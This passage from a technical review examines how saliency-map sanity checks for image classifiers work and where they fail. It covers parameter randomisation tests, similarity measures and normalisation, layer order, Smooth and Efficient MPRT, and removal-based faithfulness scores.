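Among maps with non-negative covariance, zero covariance again gives the best score. If the means are also near zero, that score is 2. In the experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2, which Binder and colleagues call conspicuous because it may point to noisy maps. It may also have another cause, since a method without noise would score 2 if its maps for the trained and randomised networks had nothing in common.

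Binder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients in deep networks of rectified linear units have noise-like statistics, an effect called gradient shattering. They expect gradient times input to show the same effect, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to show a weaker form because both average over many gradients. Methods of these kinds do best in the randomisation test.

A small calculation shows how far noise could carry a bad method. Suppose a map is the sum of a pattern that ignores the weights completely and noise that is independent before and after randomisation. If the noise has $k$ times the variance of the pattern, the Pearson correlation between the two maps is

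$$r = \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

Without noise, the correlation is 1 and the method fails. With equal parts noise and pattern, the correlation is 0.5, and with nine parts noise to one part pattern it is 0.1, which most evaluators would count as a clear pass. The part of the map a person could read is the same in all three cases. Binder and colleagues warn that tuning an explanation method to do well in this test may select its noisiest version.

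Noise can also come from the randomised network. In 2021 Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that every method they tried that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. They suggested that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. This noise isn't necessarily a defect of the method. In the linear model that Adebayo and colleagues use as an example, random weights give a gradient map of white noise, which passes the test. The map is the list of weights, so it describes the random model exactly. The similarity score doesn't show whether noise came from the network or was added by the explanation method.

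### How normalisation changes the score

Dividing the maps by constants changes the value of the score but does not remove the advantage of noise. Binder and colleagues point out that unrelated maps still have very low SSIM among all maps normalised in the same way.

By convention $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values, so maps between 0 and 1 have $C_2 = 0.0009$. Take two unrelated patches, each with a variance of 0.02. The second fraction in the SSIM formula is

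$$\frac{0.0009}{0.02 + 0.02 + 0.0009} \approx 0.02$$

Dividing both maps by ten divides the variances by a hundred:

$$\frac{0.0009}{0.0002 + 0.0002 + 0.0009} \approx 0.69$$

The patches are as unrelated as before, but if their means are zero, the whole SSIM score rises from 0.02 to 0.69. The constant was meant to matter only when a patch is nearly flat, but when attribution values are small, every patch is nearly flat by SSIM's standard.

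SSIM assigns a score of exactly 1 to any window in which both maps are zero. The shared black background that inflated Spearman correlation on MNIST therefore also inflates SSIM, even when the signs are kept. This may partly explain Grad-CAM's high SSIM scores in 2018, since Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

Evaluators usually choose one of three divisors:

| Divisor | What it sets to 1 | Main weakness |
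|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | The most extreme pixel | A single pixel determines the scale |
| Standard deviation | The average squared distance from the map's mean | The mean of a map has no clear meaning |
| Root mean square (square root of the second moment) | The average squared distance from zero | The result has no fixed range |

Binder and colleagues describe the 2018 scaling as division by the largest absolute value and object that a maximum is an unstable statistic. For normally distributed values, for example, the expected maximum keeps growing with the number of pixels, while the root mean square approaches a fixed value.

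The size of this effect depends on the map. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest absolute value averages about 3.4 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 4.4 over the 50,176 pixels of an ImageNet image. The same noise is therefore divided by a larger number in a larger image. At the ImageNet size, the maximum varies by roughly 6% from one sample to the next, which would be tolerable, and the root mean square varies by about 0.3%.

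Outliers have a larger effect. Suppose one pixel in each of two such noise maps has the value 44, ten times the usual maximum. After division by the maximum, the variance in every window without that pixel is about 0.0005 instead of 0.05. This one pixel in 50,176 raises the ceiling on SSIM for these unrelated maps from 0.009 to 0.47, but changes each map's root mean square by only 2%.

Binder and colleagues explain that the older choice of dividing by the maximum suits heatmaps, which need a bounded range and colours that people can tell apart. Comparing maps across models requires a divisor that stays steady when the maps change, so they used the root mean square for both their SSIM and their squared-error results.

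They argue against dividing by the standard deviation because it measures spread around the mean, which has no particular meaning in the gradient-based methods they consider, whereas a value of zero marks a pixel that did not contribute. The choice matters most when a map's values are nearly all positive. Suppose two maps each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and their fluctuations are unrelated. Dividing them by the standard deviation gives a mean squared error of 2, as for two maps of unrelated noise. Dividing them by the root mean square gives 0.02, as for two nearly identical maps. The second result is right for a user who reads the values as amounts, since both maps give almost equal credit to every pixel. But many heatmap displays stretch the values to the full colour range, which would make the two maps look different.

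Values normalised by the root mean square have no fixed range, so the evaluator still has to choose $L$ before computing $C_2$ in SSIM. Setting $L$ to the observed range makes SSIM independent of the maps' scale, but it also lets the extreme pixel affect the score again. With the outlier of 44, the ceiling for unrelated maps is again about 0.5.

Leaving the maps unnormalised is worse. The mean squared error is then $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 - 2\sigma_{AB}$, which grows with the variances, so a method looks more sensitive just because it produces larger numbers. The units of the input can also change the error. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, with the network adjusted to match, divides every gradient by 255 and the squared error by about 65,000. Gradient times input doesn't change, because the larger pixel values cancel the smaller gradients.

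### Measures that rescaling cannot move

An evaluator can avoid choosing a divisor by using a similarity measure that does not depend on scale. Spearman correlation depends only on the ranking of the pixels, which stays the same when a map is multiplied by a positive number. Kendall correlation also depends only on ranking, since it counts how many pairs of pixels have the same order in both maps. Pearson correlation divides by both maps' standard deviations, so any positive factor cancels. Cosine similarity is like Pearson correlation without subtracting the means, so it does not depend on scale either, but it changes when a constant is added to a map.

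| Similarity measure | Multiply either map by a positive number | Add a constant to one map |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, Kendall | No change | No change |
| Pearson | No change | No change |
| Cosine | No change | Changes |
| Squared error after division by the root mean square | No change | Changes |
| SSIM with fixed constants | Changes | Changes |
| Squared error without normalisation | Changes | Changes |

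The normalised squared error equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two measures contain the same information. Min–max scaling multiplies the map by one constant and adds another, so it does not change the Spearman, Kendall or Pearson results but can change the other measures. Taking absolute values has an effect only before min–max scaling, because the scaled map has no negative values.

These measures can still give conflicting results. Suppose two maps of six pixels have the values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 50) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 50). Their Pearson correlation is 0.99, because both maps assign most of the attribution to the last pixel. Their Spearman correlation is −0.14, because the other five pixels are in reverse order. The maps are equivalent for someone who wants to know which pixel mattered most, but not for someone who needs the full ranking.

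The example also contradicts a detail in the supplement by Binder and colleagues, which states that ranks have a non-negative covariance exactly when the attributions do. Here the attributions have a positive covariance, but their ranks have a negative one. The supplement's result for Spearman correlation still holds as long as the ranks have a non-negative covariance.

A large contradiction of this kind appears in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which proposes an image classifier with built-in explanations. The paper compares maps from before and after randomising all the weights, with a sample of 28 for each method. Among other measures, it reports the overlap between the top 10% of each map, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated rankings. Lower values indicate greater sensitivity in every column:

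| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention Rollout-ZT | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| qZACH (built-in) | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout-ZT | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

(RISE rates pixels by hiding random parts of the image, and the rollout methods combine a transformer's attention weights across layers.)

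Integrated gradients is the most sensitive method by cosine and RISE the second least, but the two swap places by top-10% overlap, so the order depends on the measure reported. *qZACH-ViT* attributes the high cosines to smooth maps, which is plausible, because two almost uniform maps have a cosine near 1 whatever their small variations look like. The rank correlation depends only on those variations. The paper also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures. Its numbers support this for the cosine and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the maps as probability distributions, but not for the rank correlation or the overlap.

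Jeanneret and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in 2025. When they randomised the final classification layer of their network, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation. Both fell below 0.5, and the researchers treated both as large changes.

Other recent papers have moved away from SSIM. *Playing the Network Backward* deliberately leaves it out, citing Binder and colleagues, and instead reports the Spearman correlation of absolute values and a correlation of histograms of gradients. These measures do not depend on the maps' scale, but Spearman correlation rewards noise just as SSIM does. *GNN-VIEW* reports Pearson correlation and adds Kendall correlation for the rankings. It randomises the weights with five different seeds and, for each prediction, shows the map *most* similar to the original. This choice is the least favourable to the method under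 test, so one lucky set of random weights cannot produce a pass. The results for integrated gradients were stable across 50 random predictions and the 50 predictions with the largest errors.

### A pass-or-fail check instead of a ranking

Binder and colleagues accept the premise of the 2018 test, that changing the weights should change the explanation, but conclude that the similarity score should serve only "as a binary test" of whether randomisation had an effect. In their 2022 preprint, they objected only to using the score to choose between two methods that both pass. In the published version, they drop that qualification and say the score should not discriminate between methods. The preprint's wording is easier to defend, because any pass-or-fail test discriminates between a method that passes and one that fails.

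The argument against ranking methods by score is strong. If one method scores 0.05 and another 0.20, the difference may come from a stronger dependence on the weights or from more noise, and the score can't distinguish the two. This follows from the formulas, so it would be true even if the occlusion results were wrong. The formulas don't show that the gradient methods score well because of noise. For that claim, Binder and colleagues rely on the earlier findings about shattered gradients, the squared errors close to 2, and the occlusion test.

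They concede that the occlusion test creates partly implausible images and that its measurements depend on how a region is altered. They still find it more relevant than the randomisation test, because it examines the trained network that people will use, whereas a network with random upper layers has no practical role.

Another doubt is that blurring a patch removes its edges and texture, and guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges. A map that only outlined the objects might therefore highlight patches where blurring strongly affects the model's output, whether or not it reflected the model's reasoning. The comparison can't exclude this because it has no edge detector as a control. On the other hand, averaging over regions of 225 pixels should have helped the gradient methods by reducing independent noise fifteenfold, and they still did worse. The occlusion results are good evidence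 that the two tests measure different things, but weaker evidence that guided backpropagation explains these networks better than the gradient does.

A pass-or-fail check also needs a cut-off, and the 2018 paper did not set one. For tests that randomise one layer at a time, Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, proposed counting a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99. They took this number from a scale of perceived image quality, which rates an SSIM of 0.99 or more as excellent similarity and anything below 0.5 as bad. The scale is based on experiments in which people compared low- and high-resolution images. Sriram and Conati chose a lenient cut-off because they wanted to detect a minimal change, and they allow for stricter thresholds.

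For a single image, their rule requires the map to change whichever layer is randomised. For a dataset, they average $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ over all layers and images and require the result to be at least 0.01. The two rules can conflict. Suppose a network has ten layers, and randomising one of them lowers the SSIM to 0.5 on every image, while randomising any other layer does not change the map. The average is 0.05, so the method passes for the dataset even though it fails on every image.

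Normalisation can also reverse the test's result. In the earlier example with variances of 0.02, dividing the two unrelated maps by a hundred raises the second fraction of SSIM to 0.996. If the means are zero, the test would then count a completely changed map as unchanged. A cut-off on Spearman or Pearson correlation avoids this problem, but a threshold derived from image quality doesn't apply to a correlation. Jeanneret and colleagues treated values below 0.5 as low without deriving that limit from anything.

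With a sensible cut-off, a failure is more informative than a pass, because noise alone can produce a pass but not a failure. If the map stays the same when every weight is random, it did not depend on the weights for those images. (When only the upper layers are random, Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map *should* stay partly the same.) Repeating the calculation on the same network would reveal noise that a method adds at random, as SmoothGrad does, but not the noise from a shattered gradient, which is the same every time. A better control would be to compare the maps of two networks trained to the same accuracy from different starting weights. If those maps differ as much as the maps of a trained and a random network, the low similarity score after randomisation is poor evidence that the method shows what the network learned.

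The 2018 paper presented the tests as a way to rule methods out, and a recent reporting checklist uses them similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks authors to report the outcome of at least one of the 2018 tests and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the weights. It also asks for separate faithfulness and stability scores, which fits the advice from Binder and colleagues to combine several kinds of evidence.

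## The order in which layers are randomised, and tests that avoid the choice

An evaluator running a randomisation test must choose which layers' trained weights to randomise first. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output. Binder and colleagues objected that this order leaves much of the network working, so an accurate map should stay partly the same, and a method can score worse for being accurate. Starting at the input instead lowers the similarity scores and narrows the gaps between methods. Efficient MPRT, a redesign from 2023, avoids the choice of order by comparing the trained network only with a fully random one. It also replaces the similarity measure with an entropy measure, which has its own settings.

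### What each order leaves in place

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. With the layers numbered from the input, these are the ones that still have their trained weights at three points in the test:

| Layer order | Step 1 | Step 8 | Step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down cascade | 1 to 15 | 1 to 8 | None |
| Bottom-up cascade | 2 to 16 | 9 to 16 | None |
| One at a time (independent) | All but one | All but one | All but one |

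In a top-down cascade, the lower layers still extract the same edges, textures and object parts, and the random layers above combine them arbitrarily. In a bottom-up cascade, the randomised first layer garbles the picture, so the trained layers above it receive signals unlike those in training. In the independent version, the evaluator restores each layer before randomising the next, so the network never becomes fully random.

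Both cascades end with a fully random network, so the order can affect only the intermediate steps, apart from chance differences in the random weights. The order matters to an evaluator who ranks methods by how fast the similarity falls or by the area under the curve, but not to one who uses only the similarity at the last step.

### Why an accurate map should partly survive

Binder and colleagues write a partly randomised network as

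$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the upper layers with their random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, nothing built on top of $\phi$ can respond to it either. An accurate map must then give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation. These matching values keep the similarity up, especially when the evaluator takes absolute values.

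To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different seeds and made LRP maps. The outline of a fish, the contours of fingers and a golf flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while a lake surface, skin and grass stayed irrelevant. A similar pattern appeared when they explained the summed activations of layer 12 alone, with no classifier on top, which supports the claim that the lower layers fix much of the map. But the evidence is a few pictures made with LRP, one of the methods whose poor test scores the argument is supposed to excuse. The argument also holds exactly only for pixels that $\phi$ ignores completely, and it does not establish how many pixels come close to that.

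Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add the copy to its output. Randomising the layer does not affect the copy. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as a sum:

$$\hat{f}(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

If the explanation method is additive, the map of the sum is the sum of the two maps, and the part for $B$, the term that isn't randomised, never changes. After one convolution in the last block of ResNet-34 was randomised, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores on three ImageNet pictures. The LRP maps barely changed. The part of each map that ran through the random weights changed a lot, but it was weaker than the part that ran through the skip connection.

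Suppose the map for $B$ has four times the variance of the map for $A$, and randomisation replaces the map for $A$ with an unrelated one. Perfectly accurate maps from before and after randomisation then have a correlation of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the whole map, would halve the correlation to 0.4, so the method would get a better test score even though its maps were less accurate.

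The skip-connection argument applies most directly to the independent test. A ResNet has no skip connection around its output layer, so a top-down cascade destroys the class scores at the first step. After that, the skip connections only preserve the features that reach the random output layer.

### A fivefold gap in activation

Binder and colleagues also proved that strongly active channels (the parallel feature detectors in a layer) tend to remain influential under random weights. Their theorem concerns one neuron whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its inputs are non-negative and include a strong group $X_L$ and a weak group $X_S$, with every strong input at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The theorem gives the chance that the weak group contributes more in total than the strong group.

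1. Each group's total is a sum of normal variables, so it is normal with mean zero. Its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs.
2. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its scale here is the ratio of the two standard deviations.
3. Because of the gap $K$, this scale is at most $\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}\,/K$, where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of inputs in each group.
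4. The weak group overtakes the strong one when the ratio reaches 1. If the strong group's total is positive, the probability of this is

$$P \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

With equal groups and a fivefold gap, the bound is $0.5 - \arctan(5)/\pi$, or about 6.3%. If only the sizes of the totals count, not their signs, the bound doubles to about 13%.

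The bound also depends on the relative size of the groups. If the weak inputs outnumber the strong ones nine to one, the bound rises from 6% to 17%. It falls to 2% if the comparison uses the average contribution per input instead of the total. The average is closer to what a viewer sees in a heatmap, where a region looks important because its pixels are bright on average.

Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using activations averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 5% to 15% of activations in each layer with the bottom 10% to 50% and found low probabilities. A fivefold gap between the two groups would not make the probabilities this low, since it gives 18% when the top 5% are compared with the bottom half. The real gaps are often far larger because at least 30% of the activations are zero in most layers of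 ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

The step from activations to maps also requires that, when two inputs both contribute positively to a neuron, the method gives the larger contributor at least as much attribution as the smaller. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and a variant of LRP meet this condition. The plain gradient does not, because the derivative with respect to an input depends on the input's weight and not on how active the input is. A plain gradient map can therefore change more under top-down randomisation and still be correct.

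All three arguments explain why maps stay similar while parts of the network still work as before. They don't apply to a map that stays the same when every weight is random, as the guided backpropagation map did for the bone X-rays in 2018. The cascade that Binder and colleagues ran on ResNet-50 apparently didn't randomise every weight, because it ended at the first convolution of the lowest residual block, which would leave the network's first layer trained.

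To repair the test, they suggest either scoring only the pixels to which the trained layers respond, or removing the part of the map that passes through skip connections and scoring the rest. They concede that both repairs are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer be universal. Their only comment on the bottom-up order is that it could behave differently, because it removes the strongly activated features.

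### Top-down and bottom-up on the same networks

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) ran both cascades on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet pictures, in a supplement to *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They divided the maps by their root mean square and compared them with SSIM. Two of the four authors had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.

Classification accuracy fell to chance, about 0.1%, as soon as the first layer was random, whichever end the randomisation started from. The SSIM scores did depend on the order. With the bottom-up order, similarity tended to fall faster, every method scored better, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺ (a variant of LRP that propagates only positive contributions), which had hardly changed in the top-down cascade, looked much more sensitive to the weights in the bottom-up cascade.

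The rankings of the methods changed less than their scores. The supplement describes the rankings as only slightly affected, although the main text cites the influence of layer order on rankings as a reason to doubt the 2018 recommendations. The supplement's description is more cautious and fits the curves, because when every method improves, the lowest-ranked one can improve most and still rank last.

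Hedström and colleagues then explained the output of an intermediate layer as well as the final output and measured how much the values changed. Randomising the first layer disrupted both explanations, while randomising the last layer changed only the final one, and by less. The first finding is informative, but the second is partly true by construction, since an intermediate layer's output does not depend on the layers above it.

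They conclude that the bottom-up order disrupts the model's processing more thoroughly and suits the test better. This answers the objection about preserved features, but it doesn't prove that the lower scores reflect better explanations. Garbled inputs may also make the maps noisier, and noise lowers SSIM. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this confounding effect and call for more experiments on the bottom-up order.

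### One method, three orders, one pair of images

A table in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* by Meijer and Bos (2025) gives the results for all three orders side by side. Their method explains why a model places two items close together or far apart. It hides random parts of one image, measures the distance to the other item each time, and keeps the masks that gave the largest and smallest 10% of distances. The sum of these masks, with one set counted as negative, is the map. For the randomisation test they used VGG-16 and Spearman correlation. These are half of the 16 rows:

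| Row | Independent | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.51 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 8 | 0.61 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 0.63 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.02 |

The fourth row has the largest contrast: 0.02 for top-down randomisation, −0.18 for bottom-up and 0.92 for independent. However, these values come from different networks. The cascades are cumulative, so by the fourth step each has randomised four layers, starting from opposite ends of the network, while the independent test has randomised only one.

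The table appears to rest on a single pair of images, a bee and a fly, with 1,000 masks. Meijer and Bos report no average over other pairs and no error bars. The last row gives some idea of the uncertainty. If the rows count steps, all 16 layers are random there in both cascades, yet the correlations are −0.22 and 0.02. The masks also have only 8 by 8 cells. If a map contains about 64 independent values, the correlation between two unrelated maps varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Of the 32 cascade results in the full table, 29 lie within two standard deviations of zero, so the differences among them mean little.

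The independent results average 0.52 from the fourth row on, which is too high for that explanation. VGG-16 has no skip connections to carry an unchanged copy of the signal past a randomised layer, so that cannot be the reason either. The software that Meijer and Bos used shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones. This preserves the weights' average and spread, and may leave more of the layer's behaviour intact.

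The correlation of 0.92 also does not clearly mean that the method failed. Distance Explainer uses only the model's outputs, so its map can stay the same only if the altered network's outputs still lead it to select much the same masks. A high correlation therefore shows that the network still behaved similarly on these masked images after one layer was shuffled. An evaluator can check this directly for methods that use only outputs by comparing the outputs before and after randomisation.

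Meijer and Bos judged the result mainly from the maps, which lost their structure after the first step of either cascade. They also wrote that all three orders gave low correlations after the first layer was randomised. That is true of the first row, but it leaves out most of the independent column.

### Smooth MPRT: averaging away the noise

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two revised tests in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and the 2024 paper sets them out in full. Smooth MPRT deals with the advantage that noisy maps have under SSIM and Spearman correlation. The evaluator makes $N$ noisy copies of the input, explains each copy with both networks, and averages the maps before comparing them:

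$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(f_\theta, x + \eta_i),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(f_{\theta_\ell}, x + \eta_i)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A low value is still good. In their comparisons, $N = 1$ is the original test. They ran it with SSIM and the bottom-up order on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using seven explanation methods and 1,000 ImageNet images.

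Averaging over 50 copies strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, which made their results worse, but barely affected guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺. This is what one would expect if noise had made the gradient methods' earlier results look too good. However, the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

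Those reductions of roughly a tenth are small compared with the effect averaging could have. In the earlier example of nine parts noise to one part pattern, averaging 50 copies would divide the noise variance by 50 and raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.85, if the noise is independent from copy to copy. Most of the gap between methods remained, so noise of this kind probably explains only part of it. Averaging would not remove noise that is similar across the copies, so noise in general could still explain more of the gap.

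The test introduces two settings, the number of copies and the noise level. Hedström and colleagues tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. They recommend 50 because the area under the similarity curve changed steeply up to that number and little after it. With 50 copies, a full cascade on VGG-16 requires 850 maps per picture instead of 17.

They give the noise level as a standard deviation of $0.2/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. The rule they cite, from SmoothGrad, fixes the ratio of the standard deviation to the input range, which would make the standard deviation $0.2 \times (x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. The two formulas agree only when the range is 1. For an input that runs from −2 to 2, the first gives 0.05 and the second gives 0.8, so anyone repeating the test needs to check the code.

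Hedström and colleagues also point out that noise may be a property of the method itself, and that users will see the noisy map, not the averaged one. Averaging the plain gradient is the same as applying SmoothGrad, so the test no longer scores the plain gradient. Smooth MPRT is therefore most useful as a diagnostic. If a method's score gets much worse after averaging, part of its original score was due to noise.

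### Efficient MPRT: a rise in entropy

Efficient MPRT drops both the layer order and the comparison between maps. The evaluator computes one map for the trained network and one for the fully random network, measures the complexity $\xi$ of each, and reports the relative increase:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map after randomisation. A positive score means that complexity rose, and higher is better. To measure complexity, Hedström and colleagues sort the attribution values into $B$ bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram:

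$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is zero when all pixels have the same value and reaches its maximum, $\log B$, when they spread evenly over the bins. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries little information about the picture, so an explanation of it should carry little information too and look closer to random.

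The experiments covered ten explanation methods and a control that fills the map with random numbers. They used 300 ImageNet pictures for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST for small convolutional networks. No method scored best on every task. The rankings differed strongly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

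The random control scored lower than under the original test, as it should, but not always lowest. In some settings LRP-ε (another LRP variant), Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins. The control's maps have the same expected entropy before and after the network is randomised, so its score should be about zero. A method that ranks below it must score about zero or less, which means its maps became no more complex, on average, after randomisation.

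Hedström and colleagues also graded the three tests with MetaQuantus, a procedure that checks whether a score stays stable under small disturbances and changes under large ones. Across 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, Efficient MPRT had the highest grade in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven and the original test in none. The grades ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the differences were smaller than the reported spread.

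Neither redesign removes settings without adding others:

| Test | Settings it removes | Settings it keeps | Settings it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth MPRT | None | Layer order, similarity measure, normalisation, treatment of signs | Noise level, number of copies |
| Efficient MPRT | Layer order, similarity measure, separate normalisation | Treatment of signs | Entropy formula, number and range of bins |

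### Is a rise in complexity a good sign?

A method that ignores the weights, such as an edge detector, produces the same map before and after randomisation and scores zero. Efficient MPRT therefore catches the fault that the randomisation test was designed to find. Unlike a similarity score, its score does not improve because of noise that is equally strong in both maps. It also needs only two maps per picture, which takes much less computation than a cascade.

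But a map can change completely without becoming more complex. If the trained network relies on the left half of a picture and the random one responds to the right half, an accurate method produces two different maps with similar histograms, and its score is about zero. The histogram doesn't record pixel positions, so moving every attribution value to a new place also leaves the score at zero. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a method is insensitive to the weights.

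The expected rise in entropy depends on the network as well as the explanation method. The gradient map of a linear model is always correct, but randomising the model raises the map's entropy only if the trained weights have a more concentrated histogram than the random ones.

For the same reason, the maximum entropy is a doubtful standard. Hedström and colleagues note that no method reached the limit for perfectly random maps, and they conclude that all the methods do poorly in absolute terms. But a perfect explanation would also fall short of that limit, which is 4.61 with 100 bins and natural logarithms. For a linear model with normally distributed random weights, the correct gradient map has an entropy of only about 3.85 if it has 50,176 values and the bins divide its range equally.

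The ceiling also gives methods with simple original maps more room to score well than other methods. A method whose original maps have an entropy of 2 can score at most 1.3, while one that starts at 4 can score at most 0.15. Dividing by the original entropy, which is meant to make methods comparable, widens this difference.

Hedström and colleagues chose 100 bins because that number performed robustly in their experiments. Two standard statistical rules for choosing the number gave inconsistent results. The number of bins can change which method scores higher. Suppose that with 100 bins, randomisation raises the entropy of method A from 2.00 to 3.00 and that of method B from 3.00 to 4.35. The score is the rise divided by the starting entropy, so A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45. If the values are smoothly distributed, using 1,000 bins instead adds about 2.30 to every entropy. A then scores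 0.23 and B scores 0.25.

Extreme pixels are a problem here too, although Hedström and colleagues count the histogram's implicit normalisation as an advantage. If the bins run from the smallest to the largest value, one outlier squeezes all the other pixels into a few bins. In the map of normal noise, a single pixel ten times as large as the usual maximum lowers the entropy from 3.85 to about 2.14. If the original map has such a pixel and the randomised one does not, the score is about 0.8, although both maps are noise. Fixing the range in advance or cutting off the most extreme values would prevent this, but would add another choice.

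Some complexity scores calculate entropy differently, treating each pixel's share of the total attribution as a probability. A completely uniform map has the highest possible entropy by this formula, but its histogram entropy is zero. A paper that reports a rise in entropy therefore has to include the formula used.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a further reason not to assume that a map with higher entropy is noisier or closer to random. It compared five measures of complexity and sparsity with LINV, its measure of noise, for six explanation methods on six ImageNet classifiers. SmoothGrad had the most diffuse maps of the existing methods by histogram entropy, but by LINV its maps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients and two integrated-gradients variants on every classifier. This evidence depends on accepting LINV as the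 better measure of noise. The paper also computed entropy on greyscale versions of the maps and did not run Efficient MPRT.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers outside the group that designed Efficient MPRT have used it. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) included it among ten scores for explanations of satellite and aerial images. They tested five explanation methods on three datasets and found that randomisation scores were more stable than scores for faithfulness, localisation or complexity.

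They also found complexity scores unreliable for classes that cover a large area. A field of crops may fill the whole picture, so an accurate map has to be spread out, and a score that rewards compact maps will penalise it. Efficient MPRT avoids the most direct form of this problem because it compares two maps of the same picture instead of rewarding compactness. Hedström and colleagues still expect its results to vary with the size of the objects. A stable score can also measure the wrong thing, so stability is only a limited reason to prefer a score.

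Others have kept the older test. Meijer and Bos cite the improved version but prefer to inspect the maps at each step. *Playing the Network Backward* reports its cascade at full randomisation, where the order no longer matters. Its separate measure of distance between path distributions requires choosing how many paths go through a skip connection and how many through the layer beside it. The paper sends half each way and acknowledges that the architecture does not dictate this convention.

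The 2026 checklist *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accepts randomisation either layer by layer or in a cascade and does not prescribe a direction. It also lists the other test from 2018, in which the evaluator trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and checks that the maps differ. This test has no layer order, and it avoids the half-random networks that Binder and colleagues object to because every layer of the second network is trained. However, it requires training another model.

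## Removal order and retraining in faithfulness scores

When a faithfulness score overwrites part of an image, the network's output may fall because the altered image is unlike its training data, not because the missing pixels mattered. ROAR (2018) addresses this by training a new network on the altered images, but that network can then learn the class from the shape of the removed region. ROAD (2022) fills in the region so that its shape is hard to detect, and does not retrain the network. This made the rankings of eight explanation methods under MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first) removal much more alike on one dataset, but not on a second. Later work also found faults in ROAR that ROAD was not designed to correct.

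### Why a fall in the output is ambiguous

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy after pixels are removed comes from the input being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures scored 76.68% on clean images but only 0.5% on the altered ones. The same architecture trained from scratch on altered pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object. Of the 76 points that the original network lost, about 63 came from unfamiliar input.

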